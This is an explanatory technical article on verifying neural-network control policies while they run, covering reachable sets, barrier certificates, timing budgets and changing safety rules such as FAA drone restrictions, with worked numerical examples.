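# Fast run-time verification of learned policies when safety specifications change

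## What does it mean to verify a policy while it is running?

Run-time verification of a learned policy means proving, while a system operates, that its policy will satisfy a stated requirement for some period into the future. A policy is a function from what a system observes to what it does next. In a small wheeled robot, it might map a position and heading to a speed and turning rate. A learned policy is one obtained by training, usually in the form of a neural network. Engineers can tell very little from its weights about what the robot will do in situations that the training did not include, so they want a proof, which requires an exact description of the system and the requirement.

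### The system and its specification

The state of a system is the list of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as position and speed. Its dynamics are a rule f that takes the present state and an action and gives the next state. Once a policy π chooses the actions, each action shapes the next state and each state shapes the next action, and engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, write it in one line:

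x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

A point on a line is about the smallest useful example. The state is the point's position x, and the policy chooses the action u = −0.5x. The dynamics add the action to the position, so the next position is x + u = 0.5x. From 1.0, the point moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25. The system is simple enough that a reader can check every claim about it by hand.

A specification is a precise statement of what the closed loop must do or avoid. An avoid specification defines an unsafe set that the state must never enter, and a reach-avoid specification adds a goal region that the state must reach. Invariance requires the state to stay in a region forever once it is inside. The point on the line satisfies this for the interval [−1, 1], since halving any number in that interval gives another number in it. A timed response specification sets a deadline for one event to follow another,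 such as requiring an answer within two seconds of every request.

Engineers usually write such statements in a temporal logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most common. Linear-time Temporal Logic (LTL) adds operators for time (next, eventually, always and until) to "and", "or" and "not". LTL has no clock, so engineers use Signal Temporal Logic (STL) for deadlines. STL attaches a time interval to the operators and builds its basic statements by comparing a real-valued quantity with a threshold. The two-second rule becomes □(request ⇒ ◇[0,2] answer), which means that at all times, if there is a request, there is an answer at some moment in the next two seconds.

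### Reachable sets

A robot rarely knows its position exactly. Suppose the sensors place the point somewhere in [0.8, 1.2]. The reachable set after one step contains every state the closed loop can reach in one step from that interval. Each step halves the position, and halving preserves order, so we can find the next exact reachable set by halving the endpoints. This gives [0.4, 0.6] after one step and [0.2, 0.3] after two.

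Checking an avoid specification now means testing whether any of these sets intersects the unsafe region. Suppose there is a wall at 0.35 and every position at or below it is unsafe. The set [0.4, 0.6] is outside the unsafe region, but [0.2, 0.3] is entirely inside it, so every possible start leads to a collision at the second step. A one-step check would pass this policy, and a two-step check would fail it. The number of steps checked is called the horizon, and a pass doesn't show whether the policy is safe beyond it. Checking that the policy reaches a goal means testing whether a set lies entirely inside the goal region. If the interval from 0 to 0.35 were the goal instead of the unsafe region, the same set [0.2, 0.3] would prove that the point reaches the goal in two steps from anywhere in the starting interval.

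A model that moves in steps can miss unsafe states between them. If the unsafe set is [0.65, 0.75], neither reachable set touches it and the check passes, yet a physical object sliding from 1.0 to 0.5 would cross it. *Case Study* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by defining the reachable set over a continuous stretch of time.

For a neural network, the exact set can take far too long to compute, so most tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one. Suppose a fast tool returns [0.3, 0.7] for the point's first step, which contains the exact set [0.4, 0.6]. Because the larger set extends past the wall at 0.35, the tool cannot verify that even this first step is safe, although no starting state leads to a collision there.

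A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe system safe, provided its model of the system is right. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. A verifier that uses over-approximations is sound because if the outer bound misses the unsafe set, so does the true set inside it. It is incomplete because the bound may overlap the unsafe set even when the true set does not, and the verifier cannot tell whether the overlap is real. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, therefore gives the possible answers as yes, no and unsure. He also explains that closed loops are harder to verify than networks on their own because the network's output affects its next input, so slack in one step compounds in the next.

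Loose bounds can still prove that a system will never leave a set of states. Chaudhury and Everett's group trained a policy for a simulated unicycle, a vehicle with a position and a heading, and found that the outer bound for step 23 lay inside the outer bound for step 22. This single containment test proved the step-22 set invariant, because no state in it could leave in one step and so none could ever leave.

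### Three activities under one name

The term "run-time verification" is older than learned policies. According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, the field has also been called runtime monitoring, trace analysis and dynamic analysis, and people disagree about how much these names overlap. For learned policies, the term covers at least three activities, and a "pass" means something quite different in each.

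| Activity | What it needs | What a positive verdict means |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the events so far | A trace (the record of the run) and the rule | The run satisfies the rule, whatever happens next |
| Predicting from the present state | The state or a set that contains it, a model of the dynamics, and the policy | No state within the horizon breaks the rule, if the model is right |
| Checking a certificate near the present state | A certificate, the state, a model of the dynamics, and limits on the actions | The certificate's conditions hold wherever the system can get to within the horizon |

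Runtime verification classically means checking the events so far. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. They want it to return "true" or "false" as soon as no continuation of the run could change the answer, and "inconclusive" until then. One of their examples is the rule that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialisation function. The verdict becomes "false" if a bad event occurs before the call and "true" if the call comes first, and later events cannot change it.

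Most safety rules can't be confirmed while a policy is running. A policy that has not yet broken the rule "never touch the wall" could still break it later. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) states the general result that a finite run can show that a safety property is violated but not, in general, that it is satisfied. If a request must be answered within two seconds, a finite trace can show whether that request met its deadline. But if every request must always be answered in time, a finite trace can only show that the rule was broken. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) therefore treats "inconclusive" as the absence of a truth value, not as a third value beside true and false. On this reading, a monitor that has reported no violation has not established that the policy is safe.

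Monitoring is attractive mainly because it requires so little. Leucker and Schallhart stress that it works on black boxes, systems for which nobody has a model, because the monitor examines one actual run, whereas model checking (an automatic method that examines a model of the system) must cover all possible runs. The drawback is that the verdict can come too late. With the wall at 0.35 and the trace 1.0, 0.5, 0.25, the verdicts are inconclusive, inconclusive, false, and the monitor returns "false" when the point is already in the wall. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) raises the same problem with the example of a car driven fast at a wall. Anyone can foresee the crash, but a monitor that only reads the trace cannot report it until afterwards. A proof about what the policy will do next has to come from prediction or from a certificate.

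**Predicting from the present state.** The verifier computes reachable sets as above, starting from the system's current state, and repeats the computation as the system moves. For example, Yang and Zhan's group trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons to steer a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, through a left turn, using 100 expert runs in a space without obstacles. They then put obstacles of random size in its path. The robot located them with its laser scanner, and their positions became the unsafe set. Every 0.2 seconds, a tool named POLAR-Express, which bounds reachable sets with polynomials, computed where the network would take the robot and checked whether that region overlapped the obstacles. If it did, a separate obstacle-avoidance routine took control.

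The network had never encountered these obstacles and did not need to, because the unsafe set is used only in the last step, the intersection. The method does require the network itself and equations for how the robot moves. Yang and colleagues start each computation from a single estimated position and use equations without a term for disturbances, so the guarantee does not cover an error in the estimated position or a slipping wheel. They leave such uncertainties to later work.

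**Checking a certificate near the present state.** A certificate is a function of the state whose properties imply that the system is safe. The usual kind is a barrier certificate B, whose sign separates safe from unsafe states. In the version that Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) use in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, B must be at least zero on all starting states and below zero on all unsafe ones, and wherever B(x) ≥ 0 the motion must satisfy

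(rate of change of B along the motion) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So B may fall while it is well above zero, but at zero it cannot fall any further, and the state never crosses over. (The survey by Manganaris and colleagues has the signs the other way round, with safe states below zero.)

For the point on the line, suppose every position above 1.5 is unsafe, and let B(x) = 1.5 − x. On the starting interval, B is between 0.3 and 0.7. Because the system moves in steps, it is enough to show that if B is non-negative at one step, it is also non-negative at the next. If B is non-negative, x is at most 1.5, so the next position is at most 0.75 and B there is at least 0.75. This proves that the point stays safe at every future step without computing any reachable sets.

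Engineers often train B as a neural network alongside the policy, but training does not guarantee that the conditions hold everywhere. Checking them over the whole state space may take too long, so Henzinger and colleagues check them only where the system might go soon. Their monitor first computes a region guaranteed to contain the state throughout the horizon, then tests the certificate within that region. The system keeps moving during the computation, so if observations come every ε seconds and the operator wants h seconds of warning, say the time it takes to stop a vehicle, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish in less than ε seconds.

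This monitor relies on known limits to the actions rather than looking inside the policy, which makes the region larger. For example, if the point is at 1.0 and the action is known only to lie between −0.6 and 0.6, the next position could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. Part of that range is beyond the 1.5 limit, although the actual policy moves the point to 0.5. In the implementation, the monitor examines the certificate only when the region intersects the unsafe set, and it does so along the boundary where B is zero. Otherwise, it passes the system immediately.

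A positive verdict here is local, because a certificate that is wrong in some states can still be right in every state that a particular run reaches, at least for a few seconds. One experiment, a simulated satellite rendezvous, used a 16-layer certificate that a full verification had already rejected. The monitor found a fault in 5 of the 323 runs when it checked 40 steps ahead, and in 181 when it checked 200 steps ahead.

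Yu and colleagues also do without a model of the dynamics. Their simpler monitor estimates the rate of change of B from its values at successive observations, and warns if the estimate violates the condition. This is trace checking applied to a certificate. It can warn before the system reaches an unsafe state, but it proves nothing about states that the system has not visited.

A value function, which has a similar use, gives for each state the smallest safety margin the system will have from there on under the best possible control. If m(x) is the margin at x itself, the value V must satisfy V(x) = min(m(x), max over actions of V(next state)). In continuous time, this condition becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation, which can also allow for a worst-case disturbance. Where V is positive, some control keeps the system safe, but the policy may not apply it. For example,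 with the wall at 0.35 and the point at 1.0, standing still keeps a margin of 0.65, so V = 0.65, but the policy u = −0.5x still drives the point into the wall in two steps.

### Before deployment and during operation

Manganaris and Giammarino's survey classifies methods for verifying learned robot policies mainly by the specifications they can handle. Methods that replace the world with a finite set of discrete states can handle the widest range of temporal rules but scale worst. Reachability analysis handles fewer rules but larger systems, and certificate functions scale best of the three but mostly prove invariance or stability. The survey presents all three as ways to show, before the policy runs, that every trajectory from every state in some initial set meets the specification. It treats run-time monitoring separately, as something that requires less computation but gives weaker guarantees,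 and divides it into retrospective monitors, which use only past measurements, and predictive monitors, which also use forecasts.

That division depends more on when a method is used than on its mathematics. The survey classes reachability analysis and barrier conditions as up-front methods, but the Turtlebot experiment uses the first at run time and the satellite monitor uses the second. A run-time claim is narrower because it covers the states near the present one instead of the whole initial set, and it may cover a few seconds instead of all time. This can greatly reduce the computation. Henzinger and Kueffner's group compare a grid over a d-dimensional space, which needs about (L/c)^d points for a function of steepness L and a precision c, with a grid along one trajectory, which needs about L/c. For six dimensions and L/c = 100, the first grid needs a trillion points and the second needs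 a hundred. The reduction is smaller for a real monitor, which does not know the trajectory in advance and has to cover a region around it.

Checking a policy while it runs is useful even when a proof already exists. The proof is about a model, and Leucker and Schallhart observe that the real system may behave slightly differently. The proof also covers only the specification it was written for. Chaudhury and colleagues want policies that a lightweight verifier can check quickly, partly because specifications may change while the system is operating.

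## Why does a change of specification call for a fast check?

### How specifications change

Safety specifications can change while a system is in use, as drone rules in the United States show. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, can close an area to drones with a temporary flight restriction. In 2025 it closed most of Chicago to non-governmental drones until at least October 12, according to Troutman's *Key Takeaways* (2025), a law firm's summary. For a policy that flew survey routes over the city, the closure would have added a new unsafe region without any change to the drone.

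An unsafe region can also move. On January 16, 2026, the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically of certain government buildings and vehicles. The notice gave no coordinates, activation times or expiry date (Commercial UAV News, 2026). The FAA could not show the zones in pilots' map apps without revealing where federal agents were (DroneXL, 2026). *FAA Replaces Controversial Roving Drone TFR NOTAM After Legal Challenge* (Savino, 2026) reports that the FAA admitted the notice was ambiguous and replaced it on April 15 after a legal challenge. Even a very fast verifier could not have checked a policy against the January notice, because drone operators did not have the location of the unsafe region.

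Regulators add and relax rules as well. In July 2025, the FAA's *Temporary Flight Restrictions for Unmanned Aircraft (49 U.S.C. Section 44812)* (2025) added restrictions over large public gatherings. DroneXL (2026) reported that, during the 2026 World Cup, the FAA was adding an exception for commercial operators authorised by the Department of Homeland Security. The exception was to appear first in the notices for Texas, so for a time the same flight could be legal there and illegal in another state.

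Sometimes only a number in the specification changes, such as a speed limit or the time allowed for an answer. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) tested policies against timed rules of this kind, including a speed limit for a policy that drives in the video game Mario Kart. A regulator, which here is a role in the experiment and not a public body, writes the rules in Signal Temporal Logic and judges a policy only by its recorded runs. The regulator also gives each rule a weight, since avoiding a collision matters more than sparing the robot some wear. The policy's safety score is a weighted sum over the rules. If the regulator changes the weights, a different policy may score highest, even though every policy behaves as before.

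None of these cases involves a learned policy under formal verification, and most of the changes are slow. DroneXL (2026) reported that the FAA's support centre tells pilots to study the airspace before take-off. News of a change also takes time to arrive. Version 9.0 of the FAA's *LAANC USS Performance Rules* sets a maximum time between data refreshes for companies that supply drone pilots with airspace data. Much faster changes come from a robot's surroundings. When its sensors detect a previously hidden box, the unsafe set grows between one reading and the next.

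Specifications may also need to change when testing or use reveals conditions that nobody knew about. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) ask how specifications should evolve in response. They consider certification based on a single snapshot before deployment poorly suited to these systems.

### Changes in the system itself

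A heavier load or a slippery floor can also invalidate a proof, but these change the dynamics, not the specification. Suppose the floor under the point on the line becomes slippery, so each action moves the point only half as far. With u = −0.5x, the next position is now 0.75x instead of 0.5x, and the interval [0.8, 1.2] leads to [0.6, 0.9] instead of [0.4, 0.6]. If the positions between 0.65 and 0.75 are unsafe, a check that uses the old interval [0.4, 0.6] will pass the system even though it can now reach those positions.

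When only the specification changes, the old reachable set is still correct and just has to be tested against the new specification. If the dynamics change, the set is wrong, and engineers need a new model before any model-based verifier can give a sound answer.

If the robot can predict a moving obstacle's path over the whole horizon, the verifier can use a single specification that depends on time. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) distinguishes this case from replacing the constraint when new information arrives.

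### Which proofs survive

A proof that a policy meets the old specification also covers the new one whenever the old specification implies the new one. A policy that answers every request within two seconds also answers within three. If the FAA shrinks a closed zone or lets some operators in, a proof that the drone stays out of the original zone is still sufficient. Relaxing a rule never makes a proved policy unsafe, though it may leave the policy more cautious than it needs to be.

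A proof that a policy avoids an unsafe set still holds after the set changes if the new set lies inside the old one. A no-fly zone that travels with a convoy fails this test every time it moves, because it closes some airspace that was open before. A change in the priority of rules leaves the proof intact if the proof covers all the rules, since priorities matter only when the policy must break one rule to keep another.

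If the old specification doesn't imply the new one, what survives depends on what the verifier computed.

A verifier can test a stored forward reachable set against a new unsafe region because, as in the Turtlebot experiment, the unsafe set is used only in the final intersection. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a study of autonomous vehicles, the unsafe set consists of boxes around the static obstacles, points along the edge of the racetrack, and the reachable sets of the moving obstacles. A new obstacle adds to this set but doesn't change the vehicle's own reachable set. *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design* (2020) applies the same idea to a robot arm. Its planner computes reachable sets for the joints in advance, combines them at run time, and intersects the result with the obstacles to find which motions to rule out.

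Some verifiers don't produce reusable sets. Chaudhury and colleagues mention an alternative in which engineers encode the specification as extra layers at the end of the dynamics and a solver searches for a violation. The result applies only to that specification, so a new one requires another run.

Stored sets also aren't enough to check every new rule. Suppose a new rule says that the point may move at most 0.7 in one step. The policy obeys it, because from x the point moves 0.5x, which is at most 0.6. But the stored sets are [0.8, 1.2] and [0.4, 0.6], with no record of which start leads to which next position. They don't rule out a jump from 1.2 to 0.4, a move of 0.8, so they can't prove that the policy obeys the rule.

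The barrier certificate B(x) = 1.5 − x was built for a position limit of 1.5. If the limit drops to 1.3, the position 1.4 becomes unsafe, but B is still positive there. The certificate is then invalid because it fails the separation condition, which requires the sign of B to separate safe from unsafe states. The policy is still safe, though, and the new certificate 1.3 − x proves it.

Now suppose the new unsafe region is the wall at 0.35. Separation fails here too, but no new certificate can help, because the policy drives the point into the wall. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives both reasons why a new obstacle can undo a guarantee: the policy was not trained to avoid the obstacle and may drive into it, and the certificate may fail to separate the obstacle from the safe states. A failed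 separation test doesn't show whether the policy is at fault, so the policy needs to be checked as well.

**Value functions.** Derajić gives the example of a robot that drives straight at a wall. If its distance from the wall is p, its speed is v and its strongest braking is a, the smallest distance it can keep is

V = p − v²/(2a),

which is the present distance minus the braking distance. At 2 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1 metre to stop. When it is 2 metres from the wall, V is therefore 1 metre. If an obstacle then appears half a metre in front of it, the true value falls to −0.5. The robot hasn't touched anything yet, but a collision is already unavoidable, while the old value function still shows a margin of a metre.

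Correcting V is easy here because the braking distance doesn't depend on where the wall is. But in general, a value function is valid only for the constraint used to compute it. According to Derajić, computing a new solution on a grid takes seconds to minutes. Grid solvers can typically handle only five or six state variables.

Engineers also can't simply compute one value function per obstacle and take the smallest value, because the robot might be able to avoid one obstacle by swerving left and another by swerving right, but not both at once. Derajić therefore requires either checking, whenever the observation changes, that the state is inside the new safe set, or adding a margin that protects it. Proofs about a fixed policy are easier to combine because, without disturbances, the policy follows a single path from each state. If each proof shows that this path misses one obstacle, together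 they show that it misses them all.

The braking example also shows why the check must be fast. If the obstacle had appeared 1.5 metres ahead, the robot would have had half a metre beyond its braking distance. At 2 metres per second, it covers that half metre in a quarter of a second. If the check takes longer, the robot can no longer stop in time.

### If reachable sets can be reused, why recompute them?

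Forward reachable sets remain valid when the unsafe region changes, but intersecting the stored sets with the new region isn't always enough to verify a policy. Suppose the point starts somewhere in [0.8, 1.2], and a new rule requires x to be below 0.55 from step 1 on. The stored set for step 1 is [0.4, 0.6], which extends past 0.55, so the check fails. The violation is real, because a start at 1.15 leads to 0.575.

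But suppose the sensors now show that the point is in [0.88, 0.92]. Recomputing from there gives [0.44, 0.46] for step 1, and every later step halves the position again, so the rule holds. The stored set had to cover starting positions that the sensors have since ruled out.

Another reason to recompute is that bounds accumulate slack with each step. A bound for step 20 contains 20 steps of slack if it was computed at the start, but only one if it was computed at step 19. Stored sets also cover a limited time, so five seconds into a run, sets that covered the first ten seconds cover only five more.

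Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2019), in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, found a way to gain much of this precision without starting again. In the example, the starting position can be written as 1 + 0.2k, where k is between −1 and 1, and the position one step later as 0.5 + 0.1k. The observed interval [0.88, 0.92] corresponds to values of k between −0.6 and −0.4, and substituting these into the second formula immediately gives [0.44, 0.46]. If the tool had stored only the interval [0.4, 0.6] for the second position, there would be no k to substitute.

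For nonlinear systems, Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, sets described by polynomials in parameters like k. They prove that the narrowed set still contains every state the system can reach from the narrower start. In their safe-control example, the method took 0.06 seconds, compared with 21.4 seconds for the previous solution.

The narrowed set is usually looser than one computed from scratch, because the algorithm bounds its approximation errors for the whole original starting set and this part of the bound doesn't shrink. In one example, with two state variables and a starting set 0.4 wide in each, after one second the bound for a single starting point is still 0.1 wide in one variable and 0.54 in the other.

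To keep the bounds tight, engineers have to divide the state space into smaller starting sets and store a result for each. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* (2022) used 256 stored sets for a quadrotor with six state variables and a horizon of half a second. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of variables that must be divided, so this preparation is practical mainly for small systems, or for larger ones in which only a few variables need dividing. If the sets describe a particular learned policy, retraining that policy also makes them useless.

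### Choosing a response

Checking the policy again while it runs is only one possible response to a new specification.

| Response | Reasonable when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A safe stop is within reach and delay is cheap | The stop may itself break the new rule |
| Retrain the policy | The change will last and the policy cannot meet the new rule | It is slow, and the new policy needs its own proof |
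| Verify again offline | Changes are rare or come with notice | Until the proof is ready, the system must wait or run without one |
| Verify again online | The change comes during a run and the policy may already comply | It needs a model and a verifier that is both fast and tight |
| Override unsafe actions | The change is brief, or the policy breaks the rule in only a few places | Interventions add up if the change lasts |

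Even stopping, the simplest response, has to satisfy the new specification. If the robot-arm planner finds no safe plan, the arm carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from its previous plan. That manoeuvre was safe among the old obstacles, but it may make the arm hit a new one. A drone inside an area when the FAA closes it can't comply by hovering in place.

Retraining is the natural choice when the policy's behaviour has to change. In experiments by Sakano's group, the designers revised the rewards in response to the regulator's findings and retrained the policy. Across six rules in the racing game and a robot navigation task, the rate at which runs satisfied the rules rose by an average of 43.8%. This improvement was measured on recorded runs, so it doesn't prove that the new policy always complies. Retraining can also be too slow to help during a run. In the timings that Lv and colleagues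 list, it took at least 18 minutes when it succeeded.

Training a policy for a new task may also undo what engineers had proved about the old one. *SafeAdapt* (2026) finds a region of network parameters in which the policy provably stays safe on the original task, and trains only within it. The guarantee is for the original task, so a new rule would still need its own proof.

With **offline verification**, keeping a robot safe at run time can take very little computation if the safety rules stay the same. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) uses a computationally intensive analysis before deployment to divide the safety module's inputs into a certified region and an uncertified one. The module's actions go straight through in the certified region, and a lightweight shield intervenes only when an action in the uncertified region is unsafe. But the certification covers only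 the properties that were analyzed, so adding a property means repeating the intensive analysis for it.

Online verification is most useful when the policy may already satisfy the new rule but hasn't been proved to, as with the point and the 0.55 limit. It can also work where full verification is infeasible, as with the certificate monitor of Henzinger and colleagues. However, Zheng and colleagues point out that some properties depend on information that isn't available during operation, and that others take too long to evaluate.

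Overriding unsafe actions, often called shielding, still requires a fast check, because the shield has to identify which actions are unsafe under the new rule. Lv and colleagues consider shielding best suited to obstacles that soon disappear. They tested a shield on two benchmarks with up to three lasting obstacles, and in 200 runs it intervened between 241 and 1,354 times, depending on the setup. Repairing the certificate once, and the policy where necessary, took less total time than shielding in every setup. Lv and colleagues have in mind places such as mines, where the surroundings are mostly stable but an occasional change is permanent.

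Some systems don't need a fast check. If the rules change twice a year, engineers can take the system out of service and verify it overnight. A slow warehouse cart that can brake within a few centimetres can usually stop and wait for a slower check.

Engineers can also prepare for changes they can list beforehand, such as a few possible speed limits or a set of zones that might close. They prove each case before deployment and look up the result when the change comes. Because proofs about a fixed policy can be combined, ten proofs, one per zone, cover all 1,024 combinations of ten open or closed zones. The lookup fails when an unlisted zone appears, or when the proof fails for some starting states and the answer depends on the system's current state.

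An operator could look up the Chicago closure before take-off, but a zone around a moving convoy can reach a drone in mid-flight. If the drone received the convoy's position, it would have to check, while flying, whether its path was still clear.

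## What must a run-time check satisfy to be of use?

### The time budget

A verdict is useful only if it arrives while the system can still act on it. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If an operator announces a forbidden zone 14 metres ahead, the vehicle can travel only 4 metres before it must brake, which takes 0.4 seconds. In that time it has to receive the announcement, check its policy against the new restriction and, if the check fails, begin to brake.

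In general, detecting the change, checking the policy and falling back to a safe manoeuvre must together take less time than the system would need to reach its first violation. Simply adding up durations can mislead, though. At a constant 10 metres per second the vehicle would reach the zone in 1.4 seconds, and stopping takes 2, so it might seem too late already. But a braking vehicle slows down, and this one needs only 10 of the 14 metres. It is safer to count back from the last moment at which the fallback still works:

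detection time + checking time + switching time < (d − v²/(2a)) / v

Here d is the distance to the zone, v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. The time budget shrinks quickly as the speed rises. It is 0.17 seconds at 11 metres per second, and there is none at 12 because the braking distance, 14.4 metres, is longer than the distance to the zone.

Standards for robots that work near people use the same arithmetic. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the protective distance from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 as

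S = w(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C,

where v is the robot's speed towards the person, w the person's speed towards the robot, T the reaction time and C an allowance for errors in perception. If w and C are zero and S is 14 metres, T comes out at 0.4 seconds, as before. If the forbidden zone moves towards the vehicle at just 1 metre per second, T falls to 0.18 seconds. Allowing another metre for an error in the measured position halves it again, to 0.09. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 moved these formulas into a normative annex, which makes them part of the standard's requirements.

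For cars, the standard ISO 26262 sets a more general time limit. The time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the time from the fault to the hazardous event (*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, 2024). *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) applies this limit to the switch from normal driving to the fallback, and requires every possible sequence of steps in the switch to finish in time. A new rule creates the same kind of deadline, even though it isn't a fault.

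Sensing and acting can use up much of the budget. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports an end-to-end delay of 277 milliseconds for one team's software in a 2025 competition for autonomous racing cars. With that delay, the vehicle in the example would have 123 of its 400 milliseconds left for the check. A human driver with a typical reaction time of 600 to 700 milliseconds would not stop before the zone. A perception system may also need several camera frames to confirm that an obstacle is real, and *Zhuyi* (2022) includes this delay when it calculates how fast a car must process images. At 20 frames per second, waiting for five frames would take 250 of the 400 milliseconds.

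Engineers have to plan for the longest delay, not the average. *COLA* (2023) cites reports from commercial self-driving vehicles travelling at 5.6 metres per second. A vehicle can avoid an obstacle 5 metres away with the average delay of 164 milliseconds, but only those at least 8.3 metres away with a delay of 740 milliseconds, from the slow end of the range. A field study in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that perception takes longer when obstacles are closer and denser, so responses may also be slow when obstacles are most dangerous.

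A run-time check can cause harm if each action has to wait for its result. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested learned driving policies with artificial delays. The policies completed more than 91% of their routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but with 200 milliseconds they completed fewer than 9% and collided on at least 83%. A slow check therefore has to run in parallel while the policy keeps acting.

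### How far ahead must each check reach?

If the policy keeps acting during the check, the system's state will have changed by the time the check finishes. The certificate monitor of Henzinger and colleagues compensates by checking further ahead. If the monitor receives an observation every ε seconds and is to give h seconds of warning, their timing theorem guarantees soundness as long as each check covers the next 2ε + h seconds and finishes in less than ε seconds.

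An example with ε = 0.1 and h = 2 seconds shows where the factor of two comes from. The monitor reads the state at time 0 and delivers a verdict by 0.1. The next verdict, which starts from the state at 0.1, may not arrive until 0.2. Until then the vehicle relies on the first verdict, and just before 0.2 it still needs two more safe seconds. The first verdict must therefore cover 2.2 seconds, or 2ε + h. If it covered only ε + h, or 2.1 seconds, the vehicle would have just 1.95 guaranteed seconds left at time 0.15, too little to stop.

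If a check takes longer than ε, Henzinger and colleagues suggest running several in parallel and allowing for the extra time. By the same reasoning, a check that takes c seconds must cover c + ε + h. With c = 0.35, up to four checks would run at once, each covering 2.45 seconds. The monitor would remain sound, but each verdict would take 0.35 seconds, leaving only 0.05 seconds of a 0.4-second budget.

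The same factor appears for a different reason in *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework in which an untrusted controller runs the robot until a decision module hands over to a trusted one. The module runs every Δ seconds and switches if any sequence of actions could take the robot out of its safe region within 2Δ. One Δ covers the wait for the next decision, and the other gives the trusted controller, which also runs only at intervals, time to act at least once before the robot leaves the region. In the paper's drone example, Δ is 150 milliseconds, so the module looks 300 milliseconds ahead.

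This rule has no separate h because the trusted controller must be able to keep the robot safe from any state in the safe region. The proof also assumes that the decision is instantaneous. If the check takes time and the fallback then has to wait to run, the engineer must allow for both delays.

The theorem of Henzinger and colleagues assumes a fixed specification, and its proof assumes that someone has already verified the first ε + h seconds. Neither assumption holds when a new rule arrives, because the specification has changed and all existing verdicts are about the old rule. If the rule changes just after an observation, the check in progress still uses the old rule. The next check starts almost ε seconds later, and its verdict can take almost another ε. With ε = 0.1, the vehicle may wait nearly 0.2 seconds, or half the budget in the braking example, for its first verdict on the new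 rule. Restarting the check as soon as the rule arrives would roughly halve this wait.

### How the monitor checks a certificate

The theorem allows any sound method for predicting where the system can go and any verifier that can test a certificate there. For their satellite example, Henzinger and colleagues chose a cone of reachable states and a barrier certificate B that is a ReLU network. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise.

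The monitor starts the cone at the current state. At each step it adds every state the system could reach next under any permitted action, and tests only these new states against the unsafe set. It uses the certificate only if one of them is unsafe.

A valid B is negative at that unsafe state and non-negative at the present one, so B must be zero somewhere in between. The monitor finds this zero by binary search. For the point on the line at 1.0, with B(x) = 1.5 − x and actions between −0.6 and 0.6, the cone reaches 1.6 after one step, where B is −0.1. At the midpoint, 1.3, B is 0.2, so the zero must lie between 1.3 and 1.6. At the next midpoint, 1.45, B is 0.05, so the zero must lie between 1.45 and 1.6. The search converges to 1.5.

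A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function. For example, the network B(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x − 1) has a single neuron. When x is below 1, the neuron is off and B is 0.5. When x is above 1, the neuron is on and B is 1.5 − x. Henzinger and colleagues use "cube" for a region in which the same neurons are on. Within a cube, B has a constant slope, so the certificate's conditions become linear inequalities, which a computer can check quickly.

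The monitor checks the cube found by the binary search, then its neighbours, which differ from it in exactly one neuron. It skips cubes outside the cone. Once it has checked those inside, it extends the cone by one step, and it continues until it reaches the horizon. If any cube fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response. The running time depends on how many cubes the cone crosses. Henzinger and colleagues warn that it may cross many when the system is near the edge of the certified region, where the system also has the least time.

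### The satellite experiment

In the experiment, a chaser satellite approaches a target and must stay within a region defined by its line of sight. The state consists of three numbers for relative position and three for relative velocity. The controller chooses new thrusts every 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor on 323 traces from random starting states, with horizons of up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds. They compared it with SEEV, a tool that verifies a certificate over the whole state space.

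| Certificate network | Full verification with SEEV | Monitor's average time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Proved valid in 50 seconds | 2.5 to 4.1 ms |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Proved valid in 253 seconds | 2.7 to 8.2 ms |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No result after two hours | 2.8 to 8.6 ms |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Rejected in 6 seconds | 3.1 to 10.4 ms |

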